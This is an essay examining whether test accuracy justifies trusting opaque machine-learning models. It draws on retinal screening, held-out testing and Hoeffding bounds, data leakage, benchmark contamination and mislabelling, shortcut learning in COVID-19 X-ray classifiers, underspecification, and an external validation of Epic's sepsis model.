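# Whether Predictive Accuracy and Empirical Validation Justify Trust in Opaque Machine Learning Models

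## The argument from accuracy to trust, and its terms

In machine learning, programmers have a computer adjust a mathematical function, called the model, until its outputs fit a large set of examples, instead of writing out the rules for a task themselves. Many of these models predict well, and many are opaque, meaning that nobody, including their makers, can fully explain how they produce a particular output. Philosophers, statisticians and users disagree about how much opacity matters once a model has passed its tests. Some think that a good enough record of right answers is reason to believe the next one. Others think that the record is not enough, at least where a mistake could lead to a patient losing their sight or a defendant losing their freedom.

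Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a well-documented case. Screening programmes look for the disease in photographs of the back of the eye. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) on 128,175 of these photographs to detect disease serious enough for referral. Ophthalmologists had graded each photograph three to seven times. The researchers then tested the classifier on held-out data, cases kept out of training and used only to estimate performance. One set contained 9,963 images from EyePACS, a US screening programme that had also supplied training images. The other contained 1,748 images from three French hospitals, which made it an external validation, a test on data from another place or population. In both sets, the recorded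 answer was the majority verdict of seven or eight ophthalmologists.

The classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each photograph, and its user chooses the threshold above which a patient counts as diseased. With a threshold chosen to miss few patients, it flagged 97.5% of the diseased US images (its sensitivity) and cleared 93.4% of the rest (its specificity). On the French images, the figures were 96.1% and 93.9%. A higher threshold raised specificity above 98% on both sets but lowered sensitivity to 90.3% on the US images and 87.0% on the French ones.

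Many older programs for this task computed features that experts had specified, such as particular lesions, but this one contains no rule about lesions. Gulshan and colleagues thought the network probably detects them anyway, but MobiHealthNews' *Google researchers use deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy* also quotes them as allowing that it might use features "previously unknown to or ignored by humans". In the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *How AI Learns to Detect Diabetic Eye Disease*, Dr. Karth, an ophthalmologist, said, "we're not actually yet sure what the system is looking at."

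Hospitals still adopted systems from this line of work, and one has screened more than 600,000 patients for diabetic retinopathy in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, compared its output on 4,537 randomly sampled patients with the agreed grades of US ophthalmologists, and found a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for the severe stages of the disease. The case for using the system rests on results like these, because nobody can state the rule by which it grades a photograph.

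### How a model can be open to view and still opaque

Companies sometimes keep a model secret, and users sometimes lack the expertise to understand it. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* sets both problems aside to examine the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access. The way models are trained helps explain this opacity.

The retinal classifier is a function with about 22 million adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts with weights borrowed from a network that classifies photographs of objects. For each retinal photograph, the computer compares the function's severity grade with the doctors' grade and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times and stops when performance on a separate part of the data peaks. The published system averages the outputs of ten networks trained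 this way.

Anyone who has the file of weights can read them and recompute any output, but reading them does not help much to understand the network. In a simple risk formula that adds a fixed number of points for every haemorrhage a doctor counts, that number has a meaning, and another doctor could dispute it. The network's inputs are pixel brightnesses, and a typical weight only fixes how strongly one intermediate quantity counts towards the next. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, draw the same contrast with ordinary statistical models, which researchers also fit to data but which still contain terms for physical quantities. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, calls neural networks fully transparent in a mathematical sense but largely unintelligible, because nobody can interpret the trained function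 in terms of its subject matter. Creel points out that an observer could follow a new image through every artificial neuron and predict the final classification, and still not know why the network got it right or how much each neuron contributed.

The standard definition of opacity comes from work on computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know some epistemically relevant element of the process at t ("epistemic" means related to knowledge). The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of the epistemically relevant elements. A process can therefore be opaque to one person but not another, and opacity that is not essential can disappear as people learn more.

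This definition depends on what counts as "relevant". Humphreys notes that one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to count, and that philosophers have long argued over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens between its input and its display. It is useful to count an element as relevant if it bears on whether the output is right. An opaque model is then one whose users and makers do not know all such elements, which leaves open whether they need to know them. Otherwise, someone who thinks that a test record settles whether to believe an output could say that the inner steps are irrelevant and the model is therefore not opaque, which would decide the dispute by definition.

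Creel divides the missing knowledge into three kinds. Algorithmic (or "functional") transparency is knowledge of the high-level rule by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models can lack it because programmers have patched them over the years with local fixes that make the code run but have no basis in climate theory. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same function with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that the field hadn't known about. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the measurements, and reading the program would not reveal this.

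A person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. The retinal engineers know the learning procedure exactly but don't know the algorithm it produced. Creel considers this loss of algorithmic transparency the main problem with neural networks. Duede applies the same scheme and thinks structural transparency is also missing, because it is unclear how the weights carry out whatever rule the network has learned.

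### Accurate, reliable, justified, trusted

People who defend or attack opaque models often conflate four claims: that a model is accurate on a test, that it is reliable, that someone is justified in believing its output, and that someone is right to trust the output or act on it. The retinal system shows that some of these claims can be true when others are false.

Predictive accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's output matches the recorded answer. On the gradable US images, at the stricter threshold, accuracy calculated from the published figures is about 97.5%. Because only 683 of those 8,788 images showed referable disease, a program that labelled every image healthy would still have scored about 92%. This is why medical papers report sensitivity and specificity separately.

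Reliability is a tendency to give correct outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that nobody has checked yet, so any claim of reliability must specify that range. Brant and colleagues drew their sample from 45 sites in one Indian state and kept only images on which all three graders agreed. Their headline figures cover only gradable photographs, and the system rejected 20.9% of the sample as ungradable, against 13.1% for the human graders. Among patients over 60, it rejected nearly a third. The clinics refer patients with ungradable images to a doctor, so a rejection leads to an extra referral rather than a missed diagnosis. One system's record also does not transfer to other systems. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a validation of several retinal AI systems in India, found sensitivities from 59.7% to 97.74%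 and specificities from 14.25% to 96.01%.

Justification concerns the person who believes the output. Goldman introduced one influential theory of it, process reliabilism, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). According to this theory, a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Perception and good reasoning qualify, but guesswork and wishful thinking do not. The process need not be perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the required share of true beliefs somewhere well above one half but leaves the exact figure vague. A person can also be justified without being able to state the justification. Goldman's example is someone who has forgotten the good evidence they once had for a belief but is still justified in holding it.

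Even with this theory, good test scores do not translate directly into justified beliefs. Severe retinopathy is rare, affecting 3.7% of the gradable cases in the Indian sample. As a result, although the system's sensitivity and specificity both exceed 96%, Brant and colleagues found that its reports of severe disease were right only 50.7% of the time, while its reports of no severe disease were right 99.9% of the time. A doctor therefore has very strong grounds for believing a report of no severe disease, but not for believing a report of severe disease outright.

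That doctor should still act on the alarm. Half of untreated eyes with the worst form of the disease go blind within five years, and a flagged patient is about 14 times as likely to have severe disease as a patient picked at random. Whether to act depends on how much harm the errors would do, so acting on an alarm can be justified even when believing it is not. Duede describes a clearer example from mathematics. Researchers trained a network to predict one property of knots from several others, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They used this as a hint about where to look, formed a conjecture, and sought to justify it by separate means, so they did not have to believe the network's individual outputs.

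Conversely, a doctor may be justified in believing an output and still gain nothing by using it. Gulshan and colleagues said that further research was needed to determine whether their algorithm improves care. Trust may also require more than reliance, which is acting on the expectation that something will perform. On many accounts, it requires a party that can take on a commitment and answer for it.

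### The argument

With these terms separated, the reasoning that leads from a good score to trust in an opaque model looks like this:

1. The model did well on held-out cases.
2. The cases it will meet are relevantly like those, and the recorded answers measure what matters.
3. So the model is reliable for the cases it will meet.
4. The output of a process that people have shown to be reliable is justified, even if nobody can explain it.
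5. Whoever is justified in believing an output may trust it and act on it.

If all five steps hold, a clinic may trust a well-tested classifier without knowing how it works. The first two steps are claims about a particular model and its data, so someone has to establish them again for each new use. Steps 4 and 5 are general principles that testing cannot establish.

Step 4 also differs from Goldman's theory in two ways. First, Goldman had in mind processes inside a person's head, so applying the theory to a machine is an extension, which Juan Durán and others have developed under the name computational reliabilism. Second, step 4 requires that someone has *shown* the process to be reliable, which Goldman's basic principle does not. This requirement helps with a well-known objection from Laurence BonJour, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Norman has a perfectly reliable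 power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. Through this power, he comes to believe that the President is in New York. The process is reliable, but Norman hardly seems justified. A clinic that has published test results for its classifier is in a better position than Norman, because it has evidence about how often the classifier is right.

Critics have questioned every step. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, warn that developers who use the test data while still choosing between models tend to get a score that overstates the chosen model's performance, which weakens step 1. Buijsman and Durán summarise Kawamleh's argument against the first half of step 2, which is that networks standing in for parts of climate models fail once conditions move too far from their training data. The second half is doubtful wherever the records are skewed. Creel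 cites scores for the risk of reoffending that rely on arrest counts in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race.

Humphreys came to reject the inference to step 3 because he thought a single egregious error, too rare to affect the overall score, can be reason enough to stop calling an algorithm reliable. Durán (2025) treats this as a serious challenge and tries to answer it in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Duede denies step 4 when the only evidence is success on held-out data, which he thinks falls short of what most scientific disciplines accept as justification. On step 5, Grote and colleagues describe work in which Genin and Grote argue that standard model tests cannot establish whether clinicians make more reliable decisions with a model's help, and that this would ideally be tested in randomised trials.

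## What a score on held-out data establishes

Developers need data both to choose a function and to estimate how often it is right, and Grote and colleagues warn against using the same data for both. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes an extreme case in which a program stores every training example with its label. The program gets all of those examples right but can only guess at new ones, so its perfect score doesn't show how well it predicts. Overfitting is the milder and more common version, in which a model fits accidents of the training data that don't recur elsewhere. Flexible models are more prone to it. Moving one of several scattered points barely changes a straight line fitted to them, but it can change a fifth-degree polynomial a lot. Deep networks are flexible enough to fit pure noise, and when they do, they fail on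 new cases.

The usual remedy is to split the data into a training set and a test set before training starts. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Developers may do anything with the training set, including trying thousands of designs on it, as long as they use the test set only to score the finished model.

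### Why the guarantee covers opaque models

Once training stops, a classifier is a fixed function, and its output on each case either matches the recorded answer or doesn't. Scoring it is like estimating the share of white marbles in a huge urn by drawing a thousand of them. If the model is right about 90% of the population, each randomly drawn case has a 90% chance of being one it gets right, and the share in a large sample will probably be close to 90%. This holds whether the function has two parameters or 22 million, and whether or not anyone can interpret them.

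In 1963, Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that puts numbers on "probably close". For a test set of n cases and any margin ε,

P(|test accuracy − true accuracy| > ε) ≤ 2exp(−2nε²),

where true accuracy is the share of the whole population that the model would get right. With 1,000 cases and a margin of five percentage points (ε = 0.05), the exponent is −2 × 1,000 × 0.0025 = −5. The chance of a score that is further off than that is at most 2exp(−5), or about 1.3%. With 10,000 cases and a margin of two points, the exponent is −8 and the chance is at most about 0.07%. Because the margin is squared, halving it takes four times as many cases.

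The same formula applies to the retinal classifier. If its 8,788 gradable US images were independent draws, the 95% margin on its accuracy is about 1.5 points. The margin on its sensitivity is wider, about 5 points, because only 683 of those images showed referable disease. Hoeffding's inequality gives wide margins because it has to hold for every possible true accuracy, including 50%, where scores vary most by chance. A standard calculation that uses the classifier's measured sensitivity of 97.5% narrows the margin on sensitivity to about 1.2 points.

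Grote and colleagues point out that these probabilities apply before anyone draws the sample. An unlucky sample can still produce a misleading score, and nobody can detect this from the score alone.

Statistical learning theory also offers a guarantee about the score on the training data, and this one does depend on complexity. A developer who picks the best-scoring function from a large set may have picked one that scored well by luck, so theorists look for conditions under which it is unlikely that any function in the set has a misleading score. These conditions limit the set's capacity, which is roughly the range of patterns its functions can fit. One measure of capacity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that can be placed so that, for every way of dividing them into two groups, some function in the set produces that division. For straight lines in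 a plane it is three, because a line can divide three suitably placed points in every possible way, but no arrangement of four points allows this.

The guaranteed upper limit on the gap between training error and true error is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of VC dimension to number of examples. Deep networks can fit random labels on large datasets, so their capacity is too large for this guarantee to be useful. Dive into Deep Learning estimates that such guarantees might require trillions of training examples, although networks often do well with thousands. If a test was flawed, someone who uses a simple linear formula can therefore still appeal to the theory, but someone who uses a deep network cannot.

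Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions for inferring a model's true error from its test score: the test cases are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. If a clinic uses the model, that population has to be the patients the clinic will see. The recorded answers also have to be correct and record what the clinic cares about, because the score is only how often the model matches them.

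Hoeffding's inequality does not show whether these conditions hold. Lin (2024), in *Internalist Reliabilism in Statistics and Machine Learning*, argues that statistical guarantees are best understood as relative to background assumptions, meaning that a method is reliable in every possible world that fits what the scientists already take for granted. On this view, the clinic's confidence can be no better founded than its knowledge of how researchers collected and labelled the images. The condition about the population may fail when the model is used at another hospital, which is a case of distribution shift. The other conditions often fail before a model is used outside the laboratory.

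### What one number hides

Suppose every condition holds, and a model correctly classifies 95% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and 95% of people who don't (its specificity). Its accuracy is then 95% at any prevalence (the share of people who have the disease). But the probability that someone with a positive result has the disease changes a great deal with prevalence, as the figures for 10,000 people show.

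| | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Sick people flagged | 95 | 1,900 |
| Healthy people flagged | 495 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Share of positive results that are right | 16% | 83% |

This is why half of the Indian system's reports of severe retinopathy were false alarms. It is also a reason to be careful with test sets to which researchers have added diseased cases. The added cases make sensitivity easier to measure, but they also make a larger share of positive results correct on the test set than in a screening clinic.

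Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold, so researchers often report a measure that doesn't, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two sick patients get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients get 0.6 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

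AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer divided every score by ten, the AUC would stay the same, but a patient whose risk had been given as 90% would now be given a risk of 9%. AUC therefore doesn't show whether a model is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 30% turn out to be positive, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration isn't enough on its own either. If 1% of people have a disease, a model that gives everyone a risk of 1% is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. A good ranking can be enough for a doctor deciding which patients to see first, but judging how strongly to believe a particular output requires calibration too.

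### Leakage

Data leakage occurs when information the model shouldn't have, such as information about the test cases, gets into its development or inputs. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) surveyed fields that had adopted machine learning and found leakage in 17 of them, affecting 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan keep a running count on a Princeton web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. At its last update, in May 2024, it covered 41 reviews in 30 fields and 648 affected papers.

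Some of the errors are elementary. In one review of research on family relations, none of the 15 papers separated training data from test data. Other errors are easier to miss. Duplicates of the same case can end up in both sets, or researchers can train a model on events that happened after the ones it is supposed to predict. A model may also have an input that reveals the answer, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs when it is predicting high blood pressure.

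Kapoor and Narayanan examined several prominent papers on predicting civil war that had reported that complex models do much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which let information pass between the two. Two more wrongly reused a dataset with values filled in this way, and a fourth included variables that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four papers. Nobody could have found the errors without reviewing the code, because they were not visible in the papers.

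The count of 648 doesn't show how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that the true number is far higher. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they point out that systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies sampled. Even a prominent paper can have leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone discovered the leakage. Leakage removes the evidence that the score was supposed to provide, though the paper's conclusion may still be true.

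### Reused tests and memorised questions

The guarantee also assumes that developers use the test set once. Scoring several models on it violates this assumption fairly mildly. If a team fixes k models in advance, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times the Hoeffding bound for a single model. For 100 models, 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, the bound rises from 0.07% to about 7%.

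Changing a model in response to its test score creates a serious problem. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that the model then depends on the test data, so a team can keep rising on a public leaderboard while the model's true performance stays the same. In the worst case, a competitor with unlimited submissions could change one answer at a time, check whether the score rises, and reconstruct the answer key without learning anything about the task.

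Reusing a held-out set seems to do less damage in practice than the theory allows. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a platform where competitors repeatedly check their progress against one held-out set before the organisers rank them on another. The evidence from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image classifiers, is less reassuring. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, notes that when researchers gathered new test images by ImageNet's original procedure, every model's accuracy fell. Years of reuse could explain some of that drop, but so could a slightly harder set of images.

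Developers train language models on text from much of the internet, which can include test questions with their answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked for this by giving four public base models (language models before their training as assistants) a few solved examples and a test question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. Some went on to produce other questions from the same test, with answers that appeared nowhere in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark together with their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example" in one of them.

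When the researchers counted every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last among the four models. Two of the others lost less than two points. The lower figure may understate ERNIE's ability, since the model could perhaps have solved some of the leaked problems anyway, but there is no way to tell how many from its original score.

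Researchers can also look for memorisation by altering the questions. On 89 coding tasks with modified requirements or starting code, the success rate of the model Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped from 83.8% to 68.0%, although the modified tasks may also have been harder. In both checks, the evidence came from the models' outputs, not their weights.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how much a model's score can rise when its training data includes information that determines the test answers. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks with four options each, in which the correct option depended on an arbitrary private fact that a model could not work out from the task. For each task, one copy of a model had seen the fact in training and another had not. Copies without the fact scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the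 model and programming language. Much of the gain remained when Singh reworded or restructured the tasks, so rewording a leaked test is not enough to remove the effect of the leak. A capable model can solve many real benchmark questions without having seen them, so these figures can't be used to correct other scores.

### Wrong answers in the key

Even a fresh test set, used once, measures agreement with the labels its makers recorded. Guo compared ImageNet's 50,000 validation labels with two later rounds of human relabelling. According to the main round, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, usually because the object they named was not in the picture. According to the other, 15.7% were wrong, and the two rounds agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of images. If the 11.1% figure is correct, a classifier could score above about 89% only by reproducing some of the labellers'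 mistakes.

These labeling mistakes are concentrated among the cases that look hardest. When models get nearly everything right, benchmark builders often make a new test from the items that the models still fail. But a correct answer also counts as a failure when the item's label is wrong. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in Guo's main group got wrong, 61% were mislabeled.

In physics, errors in benchmarks and grading software have made models look much weaker than they are. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six benchmarks. Of the 308 errors they classified, they attributed 194 to the benchmark (such as a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous question), 95 to the grading software and only 19 to the model. In one case, the software gave no credit for a tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.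 After the audit, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the auditors kept only 116 of the 202 questions. On *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the whole exam, eight models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher than on the original.

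*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided published questions by using 50 research calculations from physicists, whose answers were not publicly available. Each would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and programming tools, initially appeared to get several wrong. When the researchers took these back to the experts, the experts found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions matched the model's answer in every case. This brought its score to 49 out of 50. No model solved the remaining problem, which asked for a differential equation to match a given curve.

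Fifty cases is a small sample, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of 19 points. An exact calculation for 49 out of 50 gives a range from about 89% to almost 100%. Both figures hold only if the problems are a random sample of some population, but the researchers invited experts they knew to contribute them. Some contributors had also used AI tools while solving their problems, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out leakage.

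Corrections that start from disagreements also tend to raise scores. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions where every attempt by the model had been marked wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the answer key, reviewers following this method never check the question, and the model keeps credit it should have lost.

The ophthalmologists who graded the retinal photographs can't settle a disagreement by redoing a calculation, as physicists can. When the classifier's output differs from their majority verdict, it counts as an error, even if the verdict was wrong.

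## Why test accuracy may not carry over to use

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the population the test cases came from. Grote and colleagues note that statistical learning theory in general offers no guarantee once the distribution of cases changes, so researchers have to test how well a model performs after such a change. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, cite a classifier for diabetic retinopathy that had matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many photographs because of poor lighting.

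Engineers describe a model that copes with such changes as robust. But a model that copes with poor light may still fail with a new camera, so it matters what the model is robust *to*. Freiesleben and Grote therefore define robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which changes. A claim of robustness must also specify a domain (the range of changes under consideration) and a tolerance (how much the target may move). The target T is robust to the modifier M if, for every value m in the domain,

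d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α,

where d measures distance and α is the tolerance. The expression do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to m, for instance by photographing the same patients with a different camera.

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate with the camera its developers used, and a chain of clinics owns four other models of camera. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the classifier is robust to the choice of camera if its accuracy stays between 93% and 97% on all four. It may still fail on a camera the clinics buy next year. The right tolerance depends on how much harm errors do. Freiesleben and Grote would set a smaller tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

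Step 2 of the argument from accuracy to trust is that the cases a model will meet are relevantly like the test cases. A clinic can check this claim in parts by listing the changes it expects and measuring the model's accuracy under each. Freiesleben and Grote sort the changes by cause. Some are natural shifts, which nobody intends. For example, a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but were less common with the variants of 2022. Others are adversarial. Someone might add imperceptible noise to a picture of a mole, causing a classifier to confidently label it a malignant tumour. A model's own predictions can also change how people behave, and so change the cases it meets. Even if nothing in the world has changed, a model can fail because its training and test data were unrepresentative from the start.

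### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but not in other settings. They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes.

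At least three rules would have passed the first test: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three also give the right answer on other images from the same source, so testing on more of those images could shrink Hoeffding's margin almost to zero without showing which rule the model had learned. A held-out test detects a model that has merely memorised its training data, but it can't detect a shortcut that works equally well on the held-out data.

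Animals learn this way too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) questioned how the groups had assembled their data. X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so the groups had taken positive cases from one source and negative cases from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering on the images, then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek said in a news article from the University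 of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this allows a system to "learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks of the same kind on similar data. The negative cases came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital, and the positive cases from 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites. The networks scored highly on held-out X-rays from these two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

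The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, training networks on the Spanish data. They had expected this data to contain fewer shortcuts because its positive and negative cases came from one region. But these networks also did well on held-out images from the same dataset and poorly on images from the other one. Simpler models showed the same gap, and it persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The drop was therefore not explained by a difference in how the two datasets defined "positive".

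To find out which features the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the edges of the image and the small markers that label the patient's left or right side. The researchers then trained another kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones. It changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but it also often added or removed the side markers.

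The researchers edited images to test the features these methods had suggested. In one test, they swapped the side markers of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million (a rise of 13.85 in log odds). Hardly any of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive cases, raised the odds several hundredfold.

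DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks using methods like those behind the published models, so their results are direct evidence against those methods but only indirect evidence against any particular published model. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) later found that saliency maps consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions, but also heart monitor wires and breathing tubes. A breathing tube may well be a sign of serious illness, but a doctor who has inserted one doesn't need a classifier to detect that the patient is seriously ill.

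An external test can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray in both the original hospitals and new ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a classifier could use sex to raise its score in both. Because shortcuts could also explain part of the performance that carried over to new hospitals, the researchers attributed only a minority of their networks' performance to real signs of the disease.

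It's less obvious what is wrong with a shortcut that works everywhere a model is used. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, imagines a reliable COVID-19 classifier that partly uses the space above a patient's shoulders. He argues that its users don't *know* that its outputs are correct, because knowledge requires a belief that could not easily have been wrong, and a different posture could have changed the answer. Even if one rejects this standard, there is a practical problem. The classifier's accuracy depends on how radiographers position their patients, and hospital staff who don't know this have no reason to retest the classifier when that routine changes.

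### Equal scores, different models

Models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, so a model's failures don't depend only on the shortcuts available in its training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of some of the weights, and a number called the seed determines these choices. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed.

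The copies performed almost identically on the usual test images, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Scores on the ordinary and pixelated images had no clear correlation, so a developer could not have relied on the ordinary test scores to pick the copy that coped best with pixelation.

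The drop from 75.9% to 19.7% is an ordinary effect of distribution shift. The spread among the copies shows what D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, meaning that a training procedure could return many models with equally good held-out scores. If those models behave differently elsewhere, which one the procedure returns is arbitrary. A larger and more accurate classifier in the same study did much better on pixelated images, averaging 55.5%, and its copies differed less there. On images with altered contrast, however, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary images.

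The same thing can happen with a model that anyone can read. D'Amour and colleagues use a textbook model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from the data. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 per day. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version and less than 5% in the second.

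Epidemiologists can see from their models' equations which quantity the data don't determine, and they can measure it in another way, for example by studying how long patients stay infectious. With a deep network, nobody can list everything the training data left undetermined, so the developers have to guess which conditions might matter and run a stress test for each.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested a retinal classifier similar to the one that Gulshan and colleagues built. They made ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a predicted risk of 30% did not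 mean the same thing from both copies. A clinic could not have learned this from the standard test.

How much a model relies on a shortcut can also depend on the seed. In another experiment, the researchers trained copies of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are. The copies matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But some copies relied much more than others on stereotypes about gender and jobs when comparing a sentence about a worker, such as a doctor, with one about a man or a woman. The correlation between a copy's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

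A test result describes the particular trained model that was tested. If a company retrains its classifier, even on the same data, it has a new model, and the old model's results under unusual conditions may not apply to it.

### The same model in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive if they are treated early. In 2018, the US medical records software company Epic Systems released a model that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

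In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals and measured an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%).

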